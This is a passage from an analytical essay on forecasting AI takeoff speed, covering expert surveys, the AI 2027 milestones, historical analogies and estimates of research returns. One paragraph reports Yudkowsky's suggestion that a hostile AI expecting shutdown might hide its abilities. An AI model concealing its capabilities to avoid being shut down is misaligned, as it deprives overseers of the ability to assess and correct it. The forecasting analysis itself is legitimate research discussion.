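Expert forecasts can be inconsistent even about parts and wholes. In the 2023 survey, some respondents estimated when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. The medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Since occupations are made up of tasks, a machine that outperformed people at every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Many respondents may have pictured the adoption of AI when they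 read "occupations" and its abilities when they read "tasks". Whatever the reason, the order of such forecasts is weak evidence about the order in which capabilities will arrive.

### Hard mathematics, ordinary work

By the end of 2025, AI systems could solve some extremely difficult mathematics problems. A few months before DeepSeek's Putnam result, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems.

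For some time, AI systems were better at Olympiad mathematics than at operating an ordinary computer, which most people find much easier. In 2024, Xie and colleagues released OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in standard programs. People completed about 72 per cent of the tasks and the best AI system about 12 per cent. That same year, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad. Newer models closed most of the gap on OSWorld within two years, so it would have been badly wrong to conclude from this order that computer use would remain difficult for decades.

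A bigger gap separates benchmarks from the work that AI companies give their own models. Companies have published how often their models succeed at internal research tasks of different lengths. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares these figures with forecasts based on benchmarks. According to Naam, the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on a general capability index and METR's benchmark tasks were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. By these estimates, a model at OpenAI should have been able to do a benchmark task of almost nine hours about as reliably as a real task of 16 minutes.

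Part of the difference arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam reports that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold gap would still leave a difference of about three or four times. Benchmark designers also need tasks that a computer can score automatically, so they tend to leave out messy ones. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and the companies' success rates partly reflect those choices.

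Forecasters often measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and Tadepalli's model assumes that AI learns to do shorter tasks before longer ones. Naam's comparison suggests that length is a good guide to difficulty only among similar tasks. An AI system could complete benchmark tasks that take a person a month and still be unreliable at real research tasks that take an afternoon.

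*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests a different rule, that AI learns fastest where it can get immediate and accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn who won each one, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that quickly. Many mathematical answers are easy to check, while it may take weeks to find out whether a research idea was any good. This explains the gap between AI's abilities in mathematics and in research better than evolution does, since both are recent human skills. But the rule depends on current training methods, and it would hold much less well if developers found a good way to train AI without such feedback.

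### From coder to researcher to superintelligence

Several recent forecasts of takeoff rely on a particular order in which AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste, and then becomes superintelligent. Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue. The sequence is best known from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In December 2025 the group replaced the calculations behind the scenario with its AI Futures Model. The milestones are:

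| Milestone | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027*) | On its own, as productive as an AI company would be if all its coders were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Model) | Can replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can do all AI research and development, with research taste equal to the best human researcher's |
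| Superintelligent AI researcher | Better than the company's top researcher by twice the margin between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Better than the best humans by twice the margin between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

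Some of this order follows from the definitions. AI research includes coding, so the Automated Coder can't arrive after the superhuman AI researcher. AI research is also a cognitive task, so a superintelligence should be able to do it, unless research is one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows. But the definitions also allow all the milestones to arrive on the same day. If AI systems developed good research taste first and coding were the last missing skill, the Automated Coder and the superhuman AI researcher would arrive together. Takeoff speed depends on the time between milestones, which the definitions don't determine.

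The first gap depends on whether AI masters coding well before it acquires taste. There are good arguments that it will. Software has abundant training data, and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. The model also uses METR's measurements of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but turning those into a date requires deciding what length of task corresponds to replacing a whole coding staff. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that the right length is unclear, and that perhaps no finite length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

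Erdil's rule about variation suggests the opposite order. He expects AI to do a task earlier when the gap in ability between people is large. The best researchers seem to be much better than the median at choosing experiments, so by that rule taste should be automated early, perhaps even before coding. Erdil treats variation as only one signal, however. He sees a lack of good data as the one obstacle to automating research, but thinks developers can probably get around it by paying people to produce data and by generating it artificially. Data and feedback have been better guides so far, but two reasonable general principles still give opposite answers about taste, the step on which the whole sequence depends.

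Estimates of how quickly taste improves after that rest mostly on assumption. The AI Futures Project based its estimate on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures, which may not resemble taste at all. Kokotajlo calls it "a reasonable guess" that taste will be improving significantly by the time AI makes coding ten or a hundred times faster. *AI 2027* assumed the order of its milestones rather than deriving it. The forecasters estimated how long people would need to cross each gap between milestones without new AI help, and then how much AI would speed them up.

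The last step requires AI that is superhuman at AI research to become superhuman at nearly everything else. Chalmers left this step open when he asked whether one capacity would bring others along with it. The AI Futures Model converts research ability into general ability by a method that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes as very rough. Even within AI research, capabilities arriving in this order would not guarantee acceleration. In the model's median case, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's effect on research take 20 per cent longer than the last. The doublings got shorter in 38 per cent of the simulations. Lifland could accept the sequence and still be very unsure about its speed. He put the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year at 30 per cent, and within three years at 60 per cent.

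By August 2026 the group had a different definition. Lifland and colleagues define an Automated Coder as AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. This definition is easier to apply, because a manager could say which they would choose, but it no longer requires the AI to do everything the engineers do. Suppose a company gets 100 units of coding done with people and AI together, 60 with AI alone and 40 with people alone. It would rather keep the AI, so the AI counts as an Automated Coder, even though firing the engineers would reduce output by 40 per cent. An AI could pass this test long before a company had any reason to fire its last engineer. If someone defined the superhuman researcher by a similar choice, even the logical order would disappear, because a company might value an AI's research ideas more than its entire human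 research staff and still prefer its human coders to the AI's code.

### Davidson's gap

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff divides research and development on AI software and hardware into many tasks, rather than singling out one skill. He forecast the gap between AI that could do 20 per cent of these tasks and AI that could do them all, measured in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Crossing the gap then takes four years. If AI's help raises growth to a hundredfold a year once effective compute has grown a hundredfold, it takes three. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, Davidson expected AI to need about three years to get from 20 to 100 per cent of the work that people do, weighted by economic value.

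This approach does not depend on whether coding comes before taste, because the gap includes whichever task turns out to be last. But the forecaster must still decide how to count tasks. AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks on a list might do 5 per cent of the work by value, or 50 per cent. The forecaster must also decide what counts as being able to do a task, since the hard cases can take far longer than the typical ones, as with task B above. Finally, the forecaster needs a separate basis for the size of the gap, because the idea that AI will automate easier tasks first is compatible with both a factor of ten and a factor of a million.

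The AI Futures Model is more useful for deciding what to watch. If taste is the last obstacle, a company can look for signs that its AI models are choosing better experiments. But the AI Futures Model will have estimated the wrong gap if the last obstacle turns out to be some other skill, such as noticing that a measurement is wrong.

AI could also automate research without human-like taste, much as Deep Blue played chess without understanding it. People need taste partly because they can't try everything. Suppose one in five of a top researcher's ideas works, compared with one in a hundred of an AI system's. The AI can find just as many good ideas if it runs twenty times as many experiments. When experiments need little computing power, that may be the easier way to automate research, and the long wait between AI that can code and AI that can do research might never happen. When each experiment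 ties up thousands of chips for weeks, no company can run twenty times as many, and taste becomes essential. So the order depends on how much computing power experiments need as well as on how difficult the skill is. AI companies could measure both by recording how often experiments proposed by people and by AI succeed, and how much computing power each one uses.

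## Arguments from history and analogy

Someone who can't tell which skill AI will learn last could still try to predict takeoff speed from earlier transitions. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether this is safer than reasoning from how AI works. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their blog posts (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

### Testing ideas on nearby cases

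Hanson set out his standard in a short post called "Test Near, Apply Far". An abstraction, in his sense, is a general pattern that people use to make sense of particular cases. His argument is roughly this:

1. Inventing new theories and abstractions is very easy.
2. People can find out which ones are useful only by testing them where they already know a lot.
3. They know little about distant or unprecedented events.
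4. So they should forecast such events with abstractions that have already worked on nearer cases.

For example, a physicist who invents a new kind of matter to explain the huge voids in the distant universe should first try to find or make some of it nearby. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Hanson said he relied most on abstractions from research on economic growth, which hundreds of economists had spent decades checking against data and one another. Yudkowsky, he said, was asking people to trust new abstractions of his own.

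Hanson's main example of a similar case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools, using them to build better tools, and so on. By 1968 his team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, without having become unusually productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so a small group is unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. Better tools helped the designers but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve the designer too.

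Hanson also distrusted arguments based on the range of possible models. Yudkowsky had suggested that self-improvement would be either very slow or extremely fast by human standards, because anything in between would be a coincidence. Hanson compared this to a start-up that tries many models of demand for its product, finds that demand either stagnates or explodes in nearly all of them, and asks investors to bet on the explosion. Very few million-dollar investments return billions, however many models predict that they could. Yudkowsky replied that a few companies do grow that fast, so there can be no universal law of diminishing returns that rules it out.

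His main reply to Hanson's standard is in "Underconstrained Abstractions". He agreed that it is good to check ideas against history where possible, but pointed out that several abstractions can fit the same history and still disagree about the future. Moore's law is his best example. The record of steadily improving chips fits at least three:

- computing power doubles at regular intervals of calendar time
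- investment in chips grows even faster than computing power, and each dollar buys less progress
- computing power rises with the amount of thinking that researchers do

The historical record can't distinguish between these versions, because investment rose steadily and the researchers' brains always ran at the same speed. Suppose instead that the researchers are programs that think ten times as fast. If progress depends on calendar time, chips still take 18 months to double. If it depends on thinking, and nothing else holds the work up, they take less than two months. If it depends on investment, the answer depends on whether a faster researcher counts as more investment.

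Yudkowsky then asked Hanson how Moore's law would have gone if computers had been able to run human-level researchers in 1970, and which well-tested abstraction supplied the answer. Hanson pointed to his own growth model with machine workers, which he called early and crude. Yudkowsky objected that the model took Moore's law as given and left out minds that think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions someone can add to a tested model before it counts as untested. Hanson answered that economists normally combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labour. They do, but no economy has ever had workers whose speed doubled every 18 months, so the usual tests of growth models provide little evidence about whether this approach would work here.

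Yudkowsky's objection also applies to his own forecasts. In 2008 he argued that self-improvement would stay inside one AI system because AI programs could hardly share what they had learned. As evidence, he noted that nobody writing a new program bought ready-made "cognitive content" to plug into it. This was a true, nearby fact that anyone could check, but today developers routinely download a trained model and adapt it to a new purpose. Hanson's standard is a useful check on invention, but a pattern that meets it may still fail to hold when technology changes.

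### Growth modes

According to Hanson, world growth has accelerated in a few sudden jumps. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (written in 1998, last revised in 2000) fits the history of world output with a series of "modes", each with a constant doubling rate. He also treated the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
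| --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brains | about 34 million years | |
| Foraging | about 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | about 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 6.3 years | about 145-fold |

Another jump of this size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought a new economic mode might appear within a century, because output had grown a few hundredfold in each mode before the next one began. He called this inference weak.

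Hanson's usual label as the "slow" side of the 2008 debate is misleading, because an economy that doubles every two weeks is changing extraordinarily fast. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about where the growth would happen. Early humans could not pass their advantages on to chimpanzees, but people could copy farming and industry from one another. Hanson therefore expected a worldwide jump unless new barriers made AI advances as hard to share as early humans' advantages had been with chimpanzees.

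The pattern in Hanson's three similar jumps depends heavily on which growth modes are included and what doubling times they are given. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, the figure Hanson uses for industry, because in his model industry was still taking over from farming and growth had not yet reached its full speed. Using 15 years, which is closer to the observed figure, and leaving out brains because they are not economies gives two jumps, of about 250-fold and 60-fold. If the logarithms of such jumps follow a bell curve, the standard 90 per cent prediction interval for the next one runs from a twentyfold slowdown to a 300,000-fold speed-up. With all three of Hanson's own figures, the same calculation gives a speed-up of between about 65-fold and 470-fold, and most of that added precision comes from including animal brains in the series.

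In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a smooth curve to much the same history, using estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In his model, the growth rate tends to rise as the economy gets bigger, as in Jones's equation, but random shocks such as plagues and wars push output off course. Most of the observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. The fitted model also implied that output would become infinite, with a median date of 2047.

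Roodman took the fit as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite output. He noted that growth in income per person in the richest countries has been steady for about two centuries. World growth has not sped up since around 1970 either. The early figures are poor evidence for the shape of the curve, because most come from multiplying a rough population estimate by an assumed income near subsistence. Hanson's sudden jumps and Roodman's continuous acceleration can both fit such figures, which is the problem Yudkowsky described.

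A better argument for taking this history seriously depends on the feedback loop between population and technology that Jones described. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do research, an economy could again turn extra output into extra researchers, by building more computers. Past acceleration would then be evidence that such a loop can work. How strong the loop would be for AI depends on the returns to research, which the growth models also need as an input.

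### Sudden jumps in individual technologies

World output combines thousands of technologies, so it could grow smoothly even if each of them advanced in leaps. AI Impacts looked for such leaps. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), it defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If the record ship length had been growing by 1 per cent a year, for example, a ship 50 per cent longer than the last record-holder would be a discontinuity of about 41 years.

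By 2020 AI Impacts had examined nearly forty trends. It found ten events that clearly represented more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858 that was far larger than any before it.

The finding that a quarter of the technologies studied advanced by a huge leap doesn't generalize to all technologies, because the researchers asked people for likely examples and looked hardest where they expected to find something. They also followed many of the trends for decades or centuries, and most of that time passed without a large jump. AI Impacts thinks the base rate for all technologies is extremely low, and no argument it had seen persuaded it that a large discontinuity was more likely in AI, though it considers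 the question open.

The leaps were often in measures that nobody was trying hard to improve. Nuclear weapons increased explosive energy per kilogram by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear leap in energy per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was a leap in size but lost money as a passenger liner. So whether AI progress looks discontinuous will depend partly on whether we measure exam scores, the cost of completing a task or military power.

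Measuring discontinuities in years of progress also makes it hard to draw conclusions about speed. A 50 per cent improvement is a discontinuity of 41 years in a field that improves by 1 per cent a year, but of only seven months in one that doubles every year. AI already improves quickly, so it could change the world in a short time without rising above its trend. A low base rate of discontinuities is therefore evidence against a sudden jump above the trend, but not evidence about how steep the trend is.

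### Worse versions come first

Paul Christiano combined this kind of history with a general argument about technology. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that takeoff would probably be gradual:

1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself.
2. So someone will build a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI first.
3. That version will already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
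4. So the world will change a great deal before extremely powerful AI arrives.

For instance, he expected AI that could raise economic growth to 50 per cent a year to arrive years before AI that could raise it to 100 per cent. He turned this into a test by forecasting a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, and an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now, so even his "slow" takeoff would be a far bigger change than the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo found that world output appears to have passed the equivalent test ever since 3000 BC.

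History supports the first premise quite well. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten summary of the two men's later debate, lists chess programs, ships and computers among Christiano's examples of steady improvement. People who can make money from a technology usually build it as soon as it is barely worth having. The third premise is less secure, because a slightly worse design can have much worse effects. For example, a bomb with slightly too little uranium for a chain reaction produces no nuclear explosion. Christiano's claim therefore depends on the usefulness of AI rising fairly smoothly as the technology improves.

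The summary illustrates the opposite possibility with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200 changes everything. The curve is smooth in both years, and a historian who plotted it later might see nothing unusual. Christiano could answer that a company would put a system with an IQ of 66 to work, and would find ways to use several different systems together. The example assumes that little money can be made from AI below the human level. Companies have since made a great deal of money from such AI, although people still do most of the work that it can't.

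Yudkowsky had further reasons to expect world output to give poor warning. Regulators can keep a useful product, such as a self-driving car, off the market for years after it works, and this delay may be longer than the gap between useful AI and dangerous AI. A hostile AI that expected people to shut it down might also hide its abilities. In his September 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky pictured growth of about 5 per cent a year until a sudden end. If these objections about the link between AI and the economy are right, AI could fail Christiano's test even if its abilities grew as gradually as he expects.

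Christiano gave a similar answer to the argument from self-improvement. He argued that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. The mediocre version will already have sped up research, so the great version will make a smaller difference. This is a good reason to expect acceleration to start early, but it doesn't set a minimum length for the mediocre stage. The argument is consistent with a stage of three months or ten years. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

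### From chimpanzee to human

The example that troubles the case for gradual takeoff most is human evolution. Yudkowsky's argument goes like this:

1. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and most of the architecture seems to be the same.
2. Humans can build nuclear power stations, and chimpanzees can build almost nothing.
3. So a modest change to a mind can produce an enormous gain in what it can do.
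4. So AI may make a similar leap after a modest change.

Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, but this increase had little effect on the world. Another increase of about the same size, from chimpanzees to humans, led to agriculture, mathematics and spaceflight.

As for timing, the Astral Codex Ten summary notes that humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, in an evolutionary history of about 500 million years. The same fraction of the history of AI since 1955 is about one year. The summary calls this comparison very unlikely and forced, with good reason. Counting evolutionary history from the first mammals instead would more than double the fraction, and there is no reason based on AI to prefer either starting point.

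Yudkowsky drew a more cautious conclusion from the same facts in 2008. Selection on genes for the brain was stronger in human ancestors than in other apes, but nowhere near a thousand times as strong, so he inferred that evolution had not run into severely diminishing returns. Hanson replied that a factor of four in brain size was far from enough to show this. Measuring returns requires a scale for output as well as input, and there is no agreed way to measure how many times more intelligent a person is than a chimpanzee.

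Christiano's explanation is that evolution was not optimising for technology. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at science would have had few extra offspring, so the ability could be easy to evolve for millions of years without selection favouring it. The summary compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but has no sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should make easy improvements as they become possible.

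This explains why the human leap need not recur, but it assumes that developers can recognise an easy gain. Yudkowsky answered that human generality was a by-product, since brains that evolved for chipping hand-axes and outwitting other people turned out to be capable of nuclear engineering. He accepted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim at generality, but denied that it must therefore be smooth. Developers may pursue useful abilities without knowing which change would produce generality, and could then still come across it suddenly.

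### Culture and thresholds

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the evolutionary argument at length with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Ngo had once found it fairly compelling, but after looking at the details he came to think that a sharp shift to culture had caused part of the leap in human abilities. Once people could pass on what they had learned, each generation started from the discoveries of earlier ones.

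The timing supports him. Our species is around 300,000 years old, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Brains changed little in the last part of this period, while knowledge grew enormously. A person raised without culture would be no more able to build a power station than a chimpanzee. So in the second line of his argument, Yudkowsky compares a chimpanzee with a human brain plus thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and credits the whole difference to the brain. Yudkowsky's defenders can still say that chimpanzees have had as much time and accumulated almost nothing, so some change in the brain must have made culture possible.

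Developers train AI on human writing, so it starts with most of the culture that our ancestors had to create. Ngo suggested that humans too would have developed more gradually if there had already been another intelligent species to learn from. He also argued that we should generally expect few sudden thresholds in AI's effects, because people will do whatever AI can't yet do. If AI can do eight of the ten steps in a project, people do the other two, and the project gets cheaper before AI can do all of it.

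Yudkowsky replied that AI would have advantages over human brains. Brains can't merge or grow to many times their size, whereas developers can run more and more of an AI system, and its parts can exchange information far faster than people can talk. Ngo answered that, at the time, it was quite hard to improve a neural network's performance by giving it more computing power after training. His answer was fair in 2021 but is weaker now, because developers have built models that give better answers when they reason for longer.

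Yudkowsky's broader reply was that people should expect surprises. He argued that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that the course of AI development seems simple only because nobody knows it yet. Culture was an odd threshold in human history, so he expects odd thresholds in AI development too. This is a reasonable argument for uncertainty, but it doesn't favour a fast takeoff in particular, because an unknown threshold could also be an obstacle that stops progress for years.

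Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to a testable disagreement when they discussed the range of human ability. Ngo argued that AI would do scientific research better than the least able people well before it had general intelligence. Because those people and Einstein have very similar brains, he thought it would be surprising if the limits of narrow AI fell in the small gap between them. Yudkowsky guessed that the limits lay below the whole human range. He admitted that the range had turned out a little wider than he once thought, since programs for the board game Go took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best players. He still thought it would be strange if, for a long time, AI could hold human-like conversations and run its own companies but was not much good at science.

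They then tried to design an experiment. Ngo proposed giving people an introductory economics textbook and comparing their answers with those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had learned from a different kind of material, and that repeating sensible-sounding sentences about economics had almost nothing to do with science. He thought an AI that could debate an economics professor might still be unable to do science if it had read the arguments somewhere. Ngo didn't find this view unreasonable, but pointed out that it made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

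### Choosing a reference class

Arguments like these tend to turn into what people in this debate call "reference class tennis", in which each side bases its prediction on a different reference class, a set of past cases it considers similar to the new one. One person says takeoff will be slow because AI is an economic transition, like industrialisation. Another says it will be fast because AI is a step in the evolution of intelligence. The Astral Codex Ten summary parodies this exchange by extending it to the argument that takeoff will be slow because computers have hard cases, as turtles do.

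Nobody takes the turtle seriously, because a hard shell has nothing to do with how fast AI improves. This shows what the respectable analogies need. A forecaster who uses a reference class avoids making assumptions about how AI progress works, but has to assume that AI resembles the past cases in whatever made them fast or slow. To check this, the forecaster needs at least a rough idea of what did:

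| Past case | Speed | Likely reason | Does AI share it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farming and industry | Spread over generations | People had to copy methods and build farms, factories and railways | Partly: software spreads quickly, but chip factories and power stations take years |
| Nuclear weapons | Sudden | A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material | Only if self-improvement has a similar threshold and each round is short |
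| Chess programs | Gradual for decades | Many people worked on the same clear measure | Yes for popular benchmarks, less so for skills that nobody can score |
| Human evolution | Sudden by evolutionary standards | Selection had not favoured technology, and then culture began | Mostly not: developers want useful abilities, and AI already learns from human culture |

Yudkowsky used some of these cases, along with Bitcoin and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. But by 2013 he had concluded that the possible analogies contradict one another and that we have to reason about returns on reinvestment instead. The Astral Codex Ten summary objects that anyone who believes this should stop bringing up chimpanzees. I think a narrower use of analogies is defensible. A single case can refute a claim that intelligence never improves suddenly, though it can't show how often sudden improvements happen.

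### Does a deep theory have to make predictions?

If analogies are unreliable, people may prefer a theory of what intelligence is and how it improves. Ngo accepted that recursive self-improvement was a powerful abstraction, but in another of their 2021 conversations he said Yudkowsky's early writing had put too much weight on it. Both men took the success of deep learning as the main evidence for this, because AI had become much more capable without doing much to improve itself.

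Yudkowsky conceded a different mistake. In 2008 he had concentrated on persuading people who found Hanson convincing, and had argued that AI could advance quickly by rewriting itself. He had missed the more boring possibility that companies could make rapid progress by using thousands of specialised chips. He still thought his argument about self-improvement was correct for an AI that was already very capable, but rapid progress from chips had come first.

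Ngo argued that this defence left out a premise. To predict what will happen, a theory must be right, and nothing else can make it irrelevant. If the second condition goes unstated, a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes a mistaken prediction. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should learn to state such premises.

Ngo also asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any examples, and said his model didn't imply that he should be able to make such predictions. But he counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. By this standard, Yudkowsky's lack of predictions should count somewhat against his theory, even if it doesn't refute it.

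They disagreed more deeply over expected utility theory, the mathematical account of rational choice on which Yudkowsky based his view of how capable minds behave. Ngo wanted to know how far the theory's successful predictions, such as those in economics, supported it. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Human brains, which evolved for survival on the savannah, later got people to the Moon, and this suggested to him that a simple underlying structure lets intelligence work far outside the conditions that produced it. He felt that people who had never used a deep generalisation to understand new cases would find this hard to appreciate.

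The Moon landings show that human intelligence generalises widely. But Yudkowsky explained them after they had happened, and someone with a different theory, such as Ngo's, which emphasises culture, could explain them too. Advance predictions are valuable because they can't be fitted to the result. A theory about AI far beyond the human level may legitimately make no predictions about next year's models. In that case, those models can't confirm it, and anyone who holds it with great confidence needs other evidence.

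Ngo concluded that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, Yudkowsky should have become less sure that self-improvement would be the decisive factor, even without knowing what the revolution was. Yudkowsky accepted that another surprise could quite possibly come before general intelligence. He objected only to counting on a surprise that would bring particular benefits, which he compared to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball drawn was 37.

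## Estimates of the quantities the models need

A growth model needs numbers, but not an analogy or a deep theory of intelligence. The two most important numbers are *r*, the returns to research, and σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same period.

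Suppose efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every year. Over three years, efficiency doubles four times and the number of researchers doubles three times, so *r* is 4/3, or 1.33. If efficiency actually doubled every 14 months, *r* would be 0.86. If the efficiency figure was right but the number of researchers doubled every eight months, *r* would be 0.89. Either error would make fading progress look like accelerating progress, and errors of this size are normal. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image recognition, which Tadepalli uses, is a doubling every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of four to 25 months. In this example, that interval would put *r* between 0.5 and 3.

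### Chess and other software

Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the right answer only if both have been steady for long enough. Erdil and colleagues found that this matters a great deal for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers publish detailed records of their work. For the years 2013 to 2024, the researchers converted each gain in Stockfish's Elo rating into the increase in computing speed that would have had the same effect, so that about 99 points counted as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran each day to check proposed changes.

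Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so simple division gives an *r* of about 2.4. But when the researchers fitted Jones's equation to the whole record, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps, they got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The fitted equation does not assume that the fast progress would have lasted. If *r* is 0.83 and the number of tests keeps growing by 23 per cent a year, efficiency would eventually grow by only about 19 per cent a year.

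Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this research, treats the chess result as weak evidence against an explosion and gives it more weight than the results for other fields, because the chess data are the best available. But the data count tests, which use computing power, so they measure experiments more than thinking, the input that would grow in a software intelligence explosion. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the tests are partly a result of progress and not its cause.

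Erdil and colleagues had much less to work with in four other fields:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions are compatible) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
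| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

For each field they had one average rate of progress and the number of people publishing papers in it. They began with an almost uninformative distribution for *r*, with 90 per cent of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated it on that one rate. The update narrows the range a lot, but nobody can check how well an equation fits with only one observation.

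SAT solvers are the only field whose whole interval lies above 1, although Epoch AI describes none of the four results as statistically significant. SAT solvers also have the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in one paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

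The estimates for different fields also measure different kinds of efficiency. The threshold of 1 is exact only for the efficiency of running a system. The computer vision estimate measures training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much experience a system needs. The estimates for chess, SAT solvers and linear programming measure the efficiency of running programs, but these fields are less like research on language models.

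More years of data would not necessarily help. Erdil and colleagues also estimated *r* for productivity in the United States from 1948 to 2014 and got about 0.25, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found. But productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that, for estimating λ and β separately, 66 annual observations were only about as informative as three. The data were even consistent with the number of researchers having no effect on productivity.

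AI has the same problem. Efficiency and research input have both grown roughly exponentially, and from such data researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β but learn hardly anything about either value alone. For computer vision, the 90 per cent interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6. Chan and colleagues' figure of about 17 months for a tenfold rise in pace depends on the separate values of λ and β, so it is much less secure than their estimate of *r*. Ho and Whitfill, who supplied the exponents, describe a λ above 1 as unrealistic and hope only that the ratio is reasonably accurate.

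### Whose research counts

Using the number of published papers as research input, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for language models at 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. They also made an estimate from the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because they guess that it accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. With that weighting, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while efficiency grew about threefold. This gives an *r* of 0.96, which is about half the first estimate and below the threshold rather than above it.

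Measuring input by counting papers leaves out most of the work of training models, while measuring it by OpenAI's resources leaves out everything OpenAI learned from others. For example, language models use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a neural network, an idea that draws heavily on computer vision research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than AI companies have, so including it would lower the growth rate of total input and raise *r*.

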